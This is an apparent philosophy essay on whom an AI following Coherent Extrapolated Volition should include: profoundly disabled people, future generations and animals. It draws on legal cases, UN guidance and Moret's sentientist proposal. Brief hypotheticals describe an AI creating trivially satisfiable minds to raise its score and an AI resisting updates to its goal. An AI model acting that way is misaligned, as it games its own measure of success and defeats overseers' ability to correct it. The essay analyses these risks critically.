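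The wrong name can do harm because it makes a decision about a person look like his own consent. *Tipping the Scales* (2016) discusses a 1997 Massachusetts case in which the court reasoned that Brandon, a profoundly disabled man, would have approved treatment with electric shocks if he had been competent. The article argues that the ruling upset the balance between the usefulness of substituted judgement and its danger of abuse. Other people could more easily dispute the shocks if officials had to defend them as good for Brandon, rather than by claiming that he would have agreed to them.

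The main defence of the doctrine is equality. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court relied on it again in *Guardianship of Doe* (1992) to let carers stop tube-feeding a profoundly disabled woman in a persistent vegetative state. The court accepted a finding that she would have chosen this, and her parents and doctors agreed.

A New York case shows what the doctrine was meant to prevent. John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of bladder cancer. His mother and guardian asked doctors to stop the blood transfusions that might have given him another three to six months, because he was in pain and staff had to tie him down. *Subjective (Substituted Judgment) Standard Applied* explains that nobody could determine his wishes, so the court had to apply an objective standard and refused her request. Casebriefs' *In re Storar* notes that in a companion case the court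 let a guardian refuse treatment for a man who had made his wishes known while competent. The New York court was more honest about how little anyone knew of Storar's wishes, but it left him with fewer options than other dying patients.

This is a good argument against a crude best-interests test that always prolongs life. But a better version could have considered Storar's pain and Saikewicz's fear directly, without claiming to know what either man would have chosen. The decision about Saikewicz seems defensible to me on those grounds, because the judges did know how chemotherapy would feel to him.

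An AI that reported Saikewicz's opinion on the future of humanity would be inventing a competent version of him, as the court did, and no guardian would be there to point this out.

### Guardians who vote

Nussbaum (2003) counts justice for people with disabilities among the urgent problems that social contract theories handle badly. In 2009 she proposed that people with cognitive disabilities have equal rights to vote and serve on juries, with a guardian's help where needed. If a person can't form any view about the candidates, the guardian should vote "on that person's behalf and in her interests". Otherwise, she wrote, such people "do not count". She also argued that any reason for excluding them would apply equally to voters who defer to others and to those who know nothing about the candidates.

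Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that the woman cannot vote at all, which is a different problem from voting badly. A vote expresses a judgement, and if she has made none, the guardian has nothing of hers to carry out. Similarly, moving someone's arm in a way that she enjoys is not helping her to move it. Ordinary voters also have a right to vote foolishly, which a guardian couldn't responsibly exercise. Surrogacy suits jury service even less, because jurors must set their own interests aside. If a court summoned a guardian and her ward for the same trial, the guardian might vote to acquit in her own name and to convict in her ward's.

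They also accuse Nussbaum of inconsistency. A 12-year-old understands far more than a woman with a profound disability and has at least as strong a claim to a surrogate, yet no country gives children surrogate voters, and few people think this insults children's dignity. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey support trustees for people who cannot assess their own interests. They accept that this excludes those people from voting, and defend the exclusion as a way to protect them.

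Wasserman and McMahan seem right about voting, but most of their argument doesn't carry over to an extrapolation base. Nobody in the base acts, so the AI doesn't have to pretend that the woman has done something. Nussbaum complains that such people do not count, and including them in the base is a more direct remedy. If including the woman but not the 12-year-old is inconsistent, the AI can include both.

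Silvers and Francis hope that a trustee can help even a profoundly disabled person form an idea of a good life, as long as every part of it comes from her. Wasserman and McMahan answer that a suit is the tailor's work, however closely it fits the wearer. Their doubts about authorship also apply to an AI, which might fit its model to her habits more closely than any guardian could but would still have made most of the model. The AI can include her among the people whose volitions it extrapolates, and protect her interests, without anyone claiming that the model's political views are hers.

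### The best interpretation of someone's wishes

The UN committee on disability rights rejects both substituted judgement and best interests as grounds for taking decisions away from disabled adults. It set out this position in 2014 in General Comment No. 1, which interprets the UN disability convention's article on equal recognition before the law. If supporters still can't tell what someone wants after significant efforts, the committee says they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

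The judges in Saikewicz's case imagined what he would want if he were competent. A supporter following the General Comment's new standard would instead have noticed what calmed or frightened him, and inferred from this that he wanted to stay at the school with people he knew. This would have required much less invention, and it would probably have led to the same decision.

Going only by his resistance could also lead to a much worse result. Suppose he had an infection that a week of injections would cure. He would probably have resisted those needles just as hard, and the interpreter would have let him die. A more sensible interpreter would say that he wanted to go on enjoying his breakfast more than he wanted to avoid the injections. That may be true, but the interpreter may be substituting what is good for him for what he wants.

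Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, observes that the committee has given little guidance on the standard and warns against assuming that the best interpretation is the most accurate one. When someone has never communicated a decision, several interpretations may fit everything they do. The interpreter then has to choose on some other ground, and the person's welfare is an obvious candidate.

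The committee hasn't softened its position. It told North Korea to abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Massachusetts still uses substituted-judgement orders. In *Guardianship of M.Z*, a case from the state's Supreme Judicial Court, a hospital sought one to treat a patient with antipsychotic drugs.

CEV would itself have trouble meeting the committee's requirements. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2018) lists three features of substitute decision-making, joined by "or":

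- The law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision.
- Somebody other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will.
- The decision-maker goes by the person's objective best interests instead of his or her own will and preferences.

CEV is meant to avoid the third criterion, since it starts from what people want. But programmers would appoint the AI for everybody, including people who objected, so by the second criterion CEV would put all of humanity under something like guardianship. This would treat Ruth and the professor alike, but the committee probably intended a different kind of equal treatment.

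### Does idealisation treat disability as a mistake?

Ruth likes her job at the garden centre because the regular customers know her and nobody hurries her. She dislikes people finishing her sentences, and she thinks an easy job can be worth doing. Without her disability, she might not have come to value any of these things. Under CEV, an AI would work out what she would want if she "knew more" and "thought faster", and a disabled reader might reasonably suspect that it would treat her disability as the first thing to correct.

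"Knew more" seems fairly harmless. Learning about prices, plants and housing law gives Ruth no reason to stop liking her customers. Knowing more might even make her more confident, if she has spent years believing false insults. It might change the minds of people without disabilities most, because they would learn what lives like Ruth's are like. If Dresser is right that people are bad at predicting what life with dementia is like, some of the fear and pity in the base rests on mistakes that an AI would correct.

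"Thought faster" is more of a problem because Yudkowsky uses it for two different changes. The first is having more time to think. In his example, someone who wants a banana plans an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get it, then finds a simpler way after another week's thought. Ruth could have that extra week and still be the same person. But he says the phrase also covers thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. A Ruth with a professor's intelligence might be bored at the garden centre, but that would not show that the real Ruth was wrong to like it.

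The Saikewicz formula could help. Under it, the cleverer Ruth would be choosing for a woman who will stay as Ruth is now, so she should keep Ruth's job for her, even if she would find it dull herself. This protects Ruth's preferences about her own life as long as the cleverer Ruth doesn't come to look down on that life, a danger David Sobel raised for any ideal adviser. It gives less protection to Ruth's opinions about other people's lives. Suppose she wants a slower world with more room for people like her. If the AI raised everyone's intelligence before working out what they wanted, none of the people whose wishes it counted would need such a world, and Ruth's wish might lose much of its support.

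Another safeguard is CEV's condition that the AI should extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated. Ruth could say that she would like to know more but not to be cleverer. Some people with intellectual disabilities would want to be cleverer, and the change would then fulfil their own wish. But if Ruth wanted this, it might be because children called her stupid at school, so the AI would need to check where the wish came from. A man like Saikewicz has no view on how he should be extrapolated, so this safeguard does not protect him.

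Moret's reply that the AI alters only its models fully answers the fear that extrapolation is itself a forced cure. But the AI's model might predict that a cleverer Ruth would want the real Ruth made cleverer too, and the AI could then do so in the name of Ruth's own volition. Yudkowsky's rule that distant extrapolations should prevent things more readily than bring them about makes this less likely, since Ruth might find the cleverer Ruth's reasons incomprehensible.

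The reply also doesn't remove the insult. A government that promised to count Ruth's wishes once it had worked out what they would be without her disability would show her little respect. CEV's defenders can fairly point out that it corrects the professor as well, and that the gap between the two is small next to a superintelligence. But most professors would be flattered by the idea of a cleverer version of themselves, while Ruth has heard all her life that she would be better if she were cleverer.

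An AI could test for this problem by extrapolating Ruth twice, first with only more facts and time, and then with more intelligence as well. Where the two results agree, the AI can use either. If a wish disappears only when the AI adds intelligence, the AI should assume the wish is Ruth's own and keep it, unless the second extrapolation reveals a reason to drop it that Ruth would accept after a patient explanation. For Saikewicz, even the first extrapolation would be mostly invention, so the AI would do better to leave his mind as it was and pay close attention to what frightened him.

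## What follows for future generations?

A woman born in 2150 might understand constitutional law better than any professor now alive. She has no vote today because she doesn't exist yet, so the usual doubts about competence don't apply to her. Being able to vote in 2168 wouldn't make up for having no vote now, because the sea may have covered her city by then.

Modelling may not remove the obstacle for future generations. An AI that models a six-year-old starts from an actual mind, but a woman who would be born in 2150 has no mind yet, and whether she ever has one depends partly on what the AI decides.

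### A base that depends on its own result

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a child a few months later, they would have had somebody else. Large policies affect whom people meet and when they have children. Railways did too, and few of us would exist if nobody had invented them. Two different energy policies would lead to entirely different populations after a century or two. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

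Including future people in the extrapolation base is circular, because the AI's decision determines who will exist, and the base determines the decision. The AI could look for a self-consistent decision by assuming one, working out who would then exist, and checking that those people and the living would together choose it.

Suppose the AI must decide whether humans should settle Mars, and future people will greatly outnumber the living. If humans go, most future people will grow up on Mars and be glad of it. If they stay, most will grow up on Earth and be glad nobody spoiled Mars. Both decisions pass the test, so it doesn't help the AI choose. If instead the settlers' descendants would all long for Earth, and people on a crowded Earth would all long for Mars, neither decision passes.

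Goodin avoided a similar circle among voters by counting everyone any possible decision might affect. If we apply this to people who don't exist yet, the base must contain every possible person, including the children of couples who will never meet. Most of them would presumably favour the decision that led to their birth. The decision that created the most people would then tend to win, even if their lives were barely worth living.

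Another option is to include the people who would have been born without the AI. In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader imagines Evelyn, who has many children and wants the AI to give weight to "the people who would have existed in future generations". But most of these people will never exist once the AI has begun to act. The entry also gives a reason not to rely on forecasts of a world without the AI. People in that world might accidentally have "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their brains, and their wishes would then be a poor guide.

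### Protecting whoever comes

The non-identity problem also makes it unclear whether leaving future people out of the extrapolation base would wrong them. Suppose the living use up most of the world's resources, and Ada is born in 2250 into a much poorer world. If the living had conserved the resources, other people would have been born instead of her. As long as Ada's life is worth living, she can't say that their decision made her worse off. For the same reason, she can't say that she would have been better off if the AI had included future people.

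Parfit thought there could be a serious objection to a choice even if it was worse for nobody in particular, so he didn't conclude that using everything up would be fine. An architect designing a school puts in fire escapes without knowing who the pupils will be. Leaving out the fire escapes would be wrong even if the building work somehow changed which children were later born in the town.

An AI can protect people born in 2250 without knowing who they will be, because nearly all of them will need breathable air and want not to be tortured. Their views on questions such as religion or how families should live are much harder to predict, because they depend on who is born and how they grow up. Interests therefore seem a better guide than volitions for future people, as they are for very simple minds, but for a different reason. Future people's minds may be richer than ours, but interests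 are the better guide because nobody can examine those minds yet.

### Starting with the living

CEV starts with people alive now, so at first future people count only as far as the living care about them. Although this leaves out "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives", Yudkowsky defends starting with the six billion people alive in 2004 because they "carry the seed complexity". He seems to mean that whatever later minds value will grow out of what present minds value. He therefore thinks at least some of the key decisions are rightly ours, although later generations may rethink them.

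This is a good reason to start any forecast of future values with living people. It is a weaker reason to give the living all the influence. Parents also pass on much of what their children value, and we don't think this entitles them to decide everything for their grown-up children. Also, later generations can rethink a decision only if it is still reversible.

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage. He expects that something about humanity's future would horrify us too, however good that future was. Idealisation should reduce the risk of our vetoing a good future, because the AI would extrapolate what we would think after outgrowing such reactions. A living "Last Judge" who inspected the result would still have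 those reactions, and might reject a world that suited everyone in it.

People's concern for later generations is also selective. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered studies of a game in which players could give up money to benefit later players. One, with 1,393 participants, used groups created for the experiment, and the other, with 1,781, used Japanese and Chinese nationality. In both, people were more likely to give up money if later members of their own group would benefit, and less likely if outsiders would. A base of all living people at least includes somebody from every nation, but some future beings, such as artificial minds, might not belong to any group that living people consider their own.

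### Minds that are easy to please

The most direct alternative is for the AI to do whatever would best fulfil the volitions of everyone it expects to exist afterwards. Moret rejects this because the AI could then choose whose volitions it has to fulfil, for instance by creating enormous numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfying those.

Suppose the AI is judged by the percentage of beings whose volitions it fulfils. There are 8 billion people, and it has satisfied half of them. It now creates a trillion minds that each want only for a certain lamp to stay on, and it leaves the lamp on. Its score rises from 50% to 99.6% (1,004 billion out of 1,008 billion). If it then stopped helping people, the score would fall only to 99.2%. The AI would have little reason to keep helping anyone, and a strong reason to make more of these minds.

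The lamp example depends on how the AI adds up volitions, but other simple methods have similar problems. If the AI maximised total fulfilment, it would still gain by creating more beings that were easy to satisfy. Moret's objection therefore seems right, because an AI shouldn't be able to improve its results by choosing the beings who judge them.

### Does updating prevent this?

Under Moret's rule, the AI should, at each moment, do what would best fulfil the coherent extrapolated volition of all sentient beings that exist at that moment. When new beings come into existence, the AI adds them to the group whose volition it extrapolates and decides again. The AI would gain nothing by creating minds that like the lamp, because they don't exist when it makes the decision. It would create them only if the beings that already existed wanted it to.

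Moret argues that the members wouldn't want this. Their extrapolated volitions are what they would want if they understood the rule, and therefore knew that any new minds would soon share control of the AI. They would "know better" than to hand the future to a trillion minds with worthless wishes.

This argument is convincing about worthless wishes but not about wishes that some members share. Suppose a base has 100 members, of whom 60 want to leave the other planets wild and 40 want to settle them. The AI acts only on proposals with at least 80% support, so it does neither. If each of the 60 makes two digital minds that agree with them, 180 of the 220 members, or about 82%, will support wild planets, and their proposal will pass. The 40 could see this coming and make their own digital minds, so each side would have a reason to make minds as fast as it could.

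A defender of the rule could reply that the AI should decide who comes into existence, so that creating the extra minds would need 80% support. Moret does say that the existing members' wishes would entirely determine which beings come into existence. But people can have children without asking an AI, so to enforce this the AI would have to control all reproduction, or at least all copying of minds. That is a great deal of power to give it to keep the count fair. Even then, a bloc with 80% support could use that support once to create enough allies to win every later decision.

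The members could also manipulate the base by *not* creating people. If they knew which children would grow up to disagree with them, they might prefer to have different children. Each generation could choose successors who shared its values. Moret supports extrapolation partly because it should stop today's values from controlling the future for ever, but his rule would allow them to do so in this way.

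A related problem is that the AI's aim would change whenever the base did. Yudkowsky realised early on that a self-modifying AI with a fixed goal won't let anyone tamper with that goal. If new members would want something different, an AI whose only goal was to fulfil the present members' wishes might likewise try to prevent the next update, or make as many decisions as possible before it. The designers would have to make the AI accept updates, or hope that the present members valued the updates for their own sake.

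The new beings also cannot influence decisions made before they exist. Moret accepts that people might start something terrible, such as simulations full of suffering minds. He argues that once those minds existed, their volitions would oppose their suffering so strongly that the AI would almost certainly stop it. But even if the AI knew before creating the minds that they would beg it to stop, under Moret's rule it could consider their wishes then only if the existing members cared about them. The minds would have to suffer, at least briefly, before their own wishes counted.

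The rule still improves on CEV because it would protect new beings, once they existed, from harms the AI could still undo. It would do much less for someone born in 2150 if a decision in 2040 had permanently changed the climate.

People would have less reason to create allies if new minds had to share their makers' influence. In the example, the 60 and their 120 copies would together still have 60% of the influence. But if the rule also applied to children, someone with nine siblings would count for less than an only child, which would be unfair because nobody chooses how many siblings to have. Applying the rule only to copies might be fairer, though the difference between copying a mind and raising one could become hard to define.

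### Eight billion people and a trillion

Suppose an AI could predict the future population well enough to include it in the base from the start, and that another trillion people will be born over the next 10,000 years, or 100 million a year. If each of them has the same weight as each of the 8 billion people alive now, the living would hold 8/1,008 of the influence, or about 0.8%. Outvoting a group by sheer numbers is called swamping.

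Suppose a policy would take 100 units of well-being from every living person and give 1 unit to every future person. In total, the living would lose 800 billion units and future people would gain 1,000 billion. If the AI simply added up gains and losses, it would adopt the policy, even though each living person would lose a hundred times as much as each future person gained.

Being a small minority isn't unfair in itself. A village of 80 people holds 0.8% of the votes in a district of 10,000, and nobody thinks it should have more for that reason alone. But the villagers' neighbours exist and cast their own votes, whereas the trillion future people exist only in the AI's forecast, where a small error could outweigh everyone alive. If the AI predicted that 51% of future people would support a proposal and 49% would oppose it, supporters would outnumber opponents by 20 billion, more than twice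 the number of people now living. If the true figures were reversed, no future person could correct the error in time.

CEV would reduce this problem somewhat, because it gives less weight to volitions that are hard to predict. An AI would have to be very uncertain about whether people born in 5,000 years would want cities on Mars, but it could be much more confident that they wouldn't want today's people to poison the oceans. CEV also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so future people would have more influence over preventing disasters than over most other matters, where their influence would be weak. That seems about right given how little anyone knows about them.

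The AI could also give future people less weight. The table compares several ways of doing this for the same trillion people. A discount reduces a person's weight by a fixed percentage for each year until their birth, while a cap gives all future people together a fixed share of the influence.

| Rule | Share held by the living | Weight of someone born in 500 years (living person = 1) |
|---|---|---|
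| Equal weights | 0.8% | 1 |
| Discount of 0.1% a year | 7.4% | 0.61 |
| Discount of 1% a year | 45% | 0.007 |
| Cap of 20% for all future people | 80% | 0.002 |

Raising the discount rate from 0.1% to 1% increases living people's share from about a fourteenth to almost half, and nobody has a principled way of choosing between the two rates. Moret cites several philosophers who reject discounting someone's interests merely because they lie in the future. This seems right, since a toothache in 2500 will presumably hurt as much as one today.

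Discounting for the chance that someone will never exist is more reasonable. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out each year, people due to be born in 500 years would have less than a 1% chance of being born. But the AI's own decisions affect that chance. The more likely a policy was to cause extinction, the less weight the AI would give to the people who would never exist as a result. To avoid this, the AI would have to use the same probabilities when comparing every policy. But it would have to choose those probabilities before knowing what it will do, so the circularity returns.

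Capping future people's combined influence avoids some of these problems. With a cap of 20%, a living person would count 500 times as much as a future one, which is hard to reconcile with equality. But nobody could increase the total influence of future people by planning to create more of them. If the AI acted only on proposals with more than 80% support, a united 20% could also block any proposal. Future people would rarely be united except against disasters, where they most need protection. A capped share therefore seems the least bad of these options, though the living would have to choose its size, and a group that planned to create many new minds could still try to take most of it.

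### Seats and commissioners

In 2005 the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed something like a cap for ordinary politics, with some seats in parliament reserved for representatives of future people. The representatives would be living people who could understand bills, make speeches and vote, so the proposal doesn't require anyone unborn to be competent. But future people could never vote out a representative who neglected them. A few seats would also matter only when the other members were closely divided.

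Ekeli later suggested giving a minority of legislators the power to delay a bill that might seriously harm future people. One third of the members could postpone the final decision until after the next election, or call for a referendum. This would give voters time to think again, but those voters would all be people alive today, and they could still let the bill pass.

Wales has tried a weaker arrangement. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner who advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term, and makes recommendations. A public body that doesn't follow a recommendation must explain why, but the commissioner has no veto. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a plan for a new motorway around Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government dropped it. Cost and damage to the local environment were also major objections, so it is hard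 to tell how much her opposition mattered.

Such offices also depend on the support of living politicians. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but appointed nobody to replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary created a similar post in 2008 and turned it into a less powerful deputy's post a few years later. An AI could make representation much harder to abolish, but this would be dangerous if its model of what future people want were wrong, because it would be harder to replace than a bad commissioner.

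All these institutions rely on someone's judgement of what would be good for later generations. This has the advantage of not requiring a detailed model of an unborn person's mind, since no such mind exists. The practical question is whether living people make this judgement any better when they are assigned to do it.

### Speaking for people who aren't there

Researchers at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested this in 2014. They put students into groups of three, and each group played one generation in a chain of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first group in each chain could take 3,600 yen, which would reduce both sums available to the next group by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave the next group the same two options. Later groups faced the same kind of choice. If every group took the larger sum, the fourth could get no more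 than 900 yen.

In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group, called an "imaginary future generation", to negotiate on behalf of later groups. The representative received no extra pay and still took a share of the group's money, so a sustainable choice reduced the representative's earnings too. Groups with a representative made the sustainable choice 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

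The representatives also seem to have persuaded others in their groups. About 54% of these other members ended up favouring the sustainable choice, compared with 28% of people in groups with no representative. But some representatives didn't side with the people they were meant to speak for. Of the 33 whose final views are known, 10 favoured the larger sum.

The experiment was small, and its 60 decisions weren't independent because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The researchers also admit that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. These limitations make later studies especially useful.

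One of these, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), tested a version for individuals. Participants first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one, then returned to their own position and chose. Each person did this for 36 situations, only one of which was real and affected anyone's money. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise made people 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably.

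Kuo and colleagues also ran their own survey experiment in Taiwan, with 950 usable responses. About half the participants imagined travelling to 2050 in a time machine, and wrote about the air, the scenery and people's lives there. The researchers then told this group that they were representatives of future generations. All the participants compared four carbon taxes with having no carbon tax. The exercise made people 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose a tax. The effect was about as large for the least popular tax, which offered no rebates or tax cuts, so it doesn't seem to depend on people expecting some of the money back.

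It is less clear which part of the exercise mattered. The other participants did not do it at all, so the difference could have come from imagining 2050, from being made a representative, or from guessing which answer the researchers hoped for. Also, nobody had to pay a tax, and everyone received the same small shopping voucher whatever they chose.

Other results in Kuo and colleagues' review are mixed. In a large survey, taking the perspective of future people made respondents more willing to accept higher water rates. In Bangladesh, imaginary future generations had a significant effect in rural areas but little effect in cities. Another study found no effect on people's willingness to donate to environmental organisations. The experiments suggest that giving somebody the role of speaking for future people often helps, but that the effect depends on the setting and may be weaker when people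 have to spend their own money.

Representing the later players in the Kochi experiment was also easier than representing real future generations. The later players already existed, and participants could see them in the waiting room. The earlier groups' choices changed how much money these players would get, but not who they were. The representatives also knew what the later players wanted, which was presumably more money. Someone who speaks for the people of 2250 can be fairly sure that they will want clean air, but has to guess most of what else they will want.

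## What follows for non-human animals?

Electoral law gives neither newborn babies nor chimpanzees a vote, because neither can choose between two parties. That reason doesn't apply to an extrapolation base, whose members don't have to do anything. So if babies are included, the inability to vote is no reason to leave out chimpanzees or dogs. Anyone who wants to include every baby but no chimpanzees has to find some other difference between them.

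Philosophers have long debated a similar problem, called the argument from marginal cases, which is usually about moral status, meaning how far a being's interests matter for its own sake. Requiring language or moral judgement rules out animals but also babies and some adults, while requiring only the ability to feel pain includes nearly every human and a great many animals. Peter Singer made the argument famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), using it to argue for treating animals better. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter had a profound cognitive disability, objects to comparing disabled people to animals because people have often used that comparison as an excuse for treating disabled people badly.

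Consistency alone would allow us to leave out both the baby and the chimpanzee. But the main reasons for including a baby are that she will live in the world the AI shapes and that she already wants some things, such as an end to pain. Both reasons also apply to an adult chimpanzee, which probably wants much more than a six-month-old baby does.

### What separates a baby from a chimpanzee?

Species, the most obvious reason to exclude animals, must be a proxy for something else. If explorers found a valley of surviving Neanderthals who farmed, told jokes and buried their dead, it would seem arbitrary to leave them out because biologists put them in a different species. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought we need no further reason to care specially about human beings. That might explain why someone would use their own share of influence to help humans first, but it doesn't explain why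 a chimpanzee should have no share.

A baby will also grow up to reason and vote, while a chimpanzee won't. This difference doesn't cover a dying baby or a man born with a profound intellectual disability. Shelly Kagan has suggested that such a man matters more than an animal because he could have been a reasoning adult. But it is hard to see why a life he will never have should affect what he is owed now.

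Potential is an even weaker ground when a superintelligence is involved. In 1972 Michael Tooley imagined a chemical that would make a kitten's brain develop until the cat could think and talk like a human adult. An AI that can extrapolate minds might be able to make something similar, and Moret cites several philosophers who argue for raising animals' abilities to about our level. If the AI could do this for any kitten, every kitten would have the potential to reason.

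Inclusion in the extrapolation base shouldn't depend on having relationships with people already in it, though such relationships might seem to explain why babies count. Joseph Saikewicz's only known relatives, his sisters, preferred not to be involved in his case, and it would be cruel to leave him out for that. Many dogs have far closer ties to people than he had to his sisters. Relationships give the people in them reasons to care for each other, but they don't give an AI a reason to ignore everyone without such ties.

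The remaining candidate is the power to object. A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, a post arguing that AI should benefit all sentient beings, says that critics of a human-only base confuse morality with game theory. On this view, the base is a coalition of those whose cooperation is needed to build the AI. Animals aren't in it because nobody needs their agreement, and they will get whatever share the members choose to give them.

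This might make a human-only base practical, but it doesn't distinguish babies from chimpanzees, because nobody needs the agreement of either. The same reasoning would support including chimpanzees if enough powerful people insisted on it, as parents would insist on including their babies.

None of these differences justifies including every human and no animals. But a being can have a claim to consideration without having a volition about most questions, so this doesn't imply that an AI should idealise chimpanzees and let them help plan the future.

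### Extrapolating every sentient being

Moret calls his alternative Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or SCEV. Its goal is to fulfil what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. He would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, but he doesn't say how small a chance is negligible. The threshold would matter little for pigs, since there is wide agreement that vertebrates are sentient, but it could matter a great deal for mites.

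His main argument concerns suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. He describes several ways in which an AI that followed only human volitions might cause or allow it:

- People who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets, where most of them could lead miserable lives. A badly cleaned spaceship might start the same process by accident, if it carried microbes that eventually evolved into animals.
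- The AI might build parts of itself that can suffer. Pain probably evolved because it helps to guide behaviour, and an AI might find it useful for the same reason.
- The AI might run detailed simulations of history or of natural environments, and the simulated creatures might have feelings.

Moret thinks non-humans are much more likely than humans to be the victims. Digital minds may be easy to copy. Wild animals reproduce without anyone's help, whereas humans in a terrible situation would try to escape it, improve it or stop having children. Suffering is also harder to recognise in a strange kind of mind, so someone might create billions of such minds without realising that they suffer. Moret argues that the outcome would be so bad that even a fairly small chance of it gives us a very strong reason to prefer SCEV.

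But it is unclear how much extrapolating the volitions of today's animals would help to prevent this. A hen has no opinion about spaceships, and nobody knows whether an idealised hen would care about suffering in a simulation. Most of the protection comes from Moret's promise to add the victims once they exist, and an AI could make that promise without extrapolating the volitions of today's animals.

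Small chances of vast suffering also count against SCEV, as Moret acknowledges. An AI that valued digital minds would have a reason to create many of them. If it misjudged what they felt, it could cause the suffering it was trying to prevent, while an AI that didn't care about digital minds might never have created so many. In a worse accident, which he calls SignFlip, a mistake in the AI's goal makes it pursue the opposite of what all sentient beings want. Such accidents are worst when the AI understands well what matters to its victims.

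An AI with a reversed version of human volition would be a disaster for humans too, so this worry, taken to its conclusion, would favour an AI that understood nobody's wishes. It is a reason to be careful about building any AI that extrapolates volition, and to hesitate over SCEV in particular. Moret also fears a backlash from people who want only humans in the base. He concludes that the reasons for SCEV are strong but that other reasons might outweigh them, and he leaves open whether anybody should attempt it.

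### Animals with plans of their own

The Arbital entry suggests that extrapolated animals might have "really damn weird preferences". For example, they might outvote us and choose a world in which the AI made them "God-Emperors" who ruled over other, suffering animals. The entry also discusses adding aliens to the base, and compares their possible wishes to those of an ichneumonid wasp. Many of these wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat.

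Moret considers a milder version of the objection, in which predators' taste for hunting makes the AI violent. He replies that SCEV would include the victims too. The desire to be free of unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, and a world of vast suffering would contain a vast number of beings with that desire. If the AI extrapolated only human volitions, only the humans who happened to care would oppose such a world.

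This works well for cats and mice, because there are more mice than cats, and a mouse presumably wants to avoid being tortured more than a cat wants to play with it. The emperors would face similar opposition if their subjects were in the extrapolation base.

But Moret also uses this reply to reassure people that animals' strange wishes wouldn't harm humans, and it is much weaker for that purpose because it covers only outcomes that involve terrible suffering. Suppose the idealised animals wanted people to leave Europe so that forests could grow there, and the AI could arrange this gently. People would lose their homes, but nobody would be in agony, so the desire Moret relies on wouldn't protect them. Their protection would depend on whether their other wishes carried enough weight.

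Moret's reply requires only that a mouse feels pain and wants it to stop. That is true of the mouse as it is now, so the reply doesn't need extrapolated volitions. An AI that gave weight to every animal's interest in not suffering would protect the mouse equally well. Most of the risk comes from the extrapolation. Without it, a squirrel has no idealised self that could plan to become emperor, so the problem that the reply is supposed to solve doesn't arise.

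Using animals' interests instead of their volitions doesn't remove the conflict between predators and prey. A fox has an interest in eating and a rabbit has an interest in not being eaten. An AI might one day feed foxes something else and limit the number of rabbits by contraception, but that would turn the countryside into something like a zoo, which many people would hate. People would at least be disagreeing openly about what is good for foxes, rabbits and people, whereas an AI that extrapolated volitions might settle the matter by working out what a hypothetical fox would want.

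### Is it undemocratic to include animals?

Moret accepts that most people probably wouldn't vote for an AI that gave animals' interests equal consideration, so critics could call it undemocratic to build one anyway. He answers that this objection assumes only humans have a claim to representation. Under the all-affected principle, animals have one too, since a superintelligence would affect them as much as anyone. He therefore considers SCEV more democratic than CEV.

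The usual argument for excluding animals is that democracy is for agents and a hen can't take part. That argument is much weaker here because nobody in the extrapolation base takes part. The rival all-subjected principle seems to exclude hens, since a hen can't obey or break a law. But an AI that controlled the physical world wouldn't need hens or people to obey it, so being subject to its decisions might be much the same as being affected by them.

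Moret's answer works less well against a complaint about procedure. A few programmers who put animals in the base against most people's wishes would be imposing their own view, even if it was correct. Programmers who chose a human-only base without asking anyone would be doing the same. A referendum wouldn't help, because only people could vote in it, which is the boundary problem again. The democratic objection therefore gives no special support to a human-only base, though Moret's answer doesn't entitle the programmers to overrule everybody else.

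### How much of the base would be human?

Farmed animals already outnumber people. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* estimates that about 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any time, or 74% of all land livestock. *The scale of animal agriculture* estimates that about 24 billion chickens, 2.2 billion sheep and goats, 1.7 billion cattle and buffaloes, 1 billion pigs and 103 billion fish are being farmed at any time. If the extrapolation base included all of these animals and gave each individual an equal share of influence, the world's 8 billion people would together hold about 5.7%.

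Wild animals are far more numerous. In Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, Tomasik estimates that there are 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion or more fish, though he calls his estimates amateur.

Few people would give a fish the same weight as a person. We could instead weight each species by its welfare range, meaning how good or bad its members' lives can be compared with a human's. *The scale of animal agriculture* gives a pig 0.515, cattle, sheep and goats 0.5, a chicken 0.332 and a fish 0.089, where a human is 1. We could also weight species by neuron count. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, pigs about 2.2 billion, chickens about 0.2 billion and a small fish such as a zebrafish about 10 million. The table shows the human share under each method, assuming 3 billion neurons for cattle, sheep and goats, and treating all fish alike.

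| Members of the base | One share each | Welfare weights | Neuron counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and farmed land animals | 22% | 44% | 97% |
| Those and farmed fish | 5.7% | 29% | 97% |
| Those and 10 trillion wild fish | 0.08% | 0.9% | 85% |

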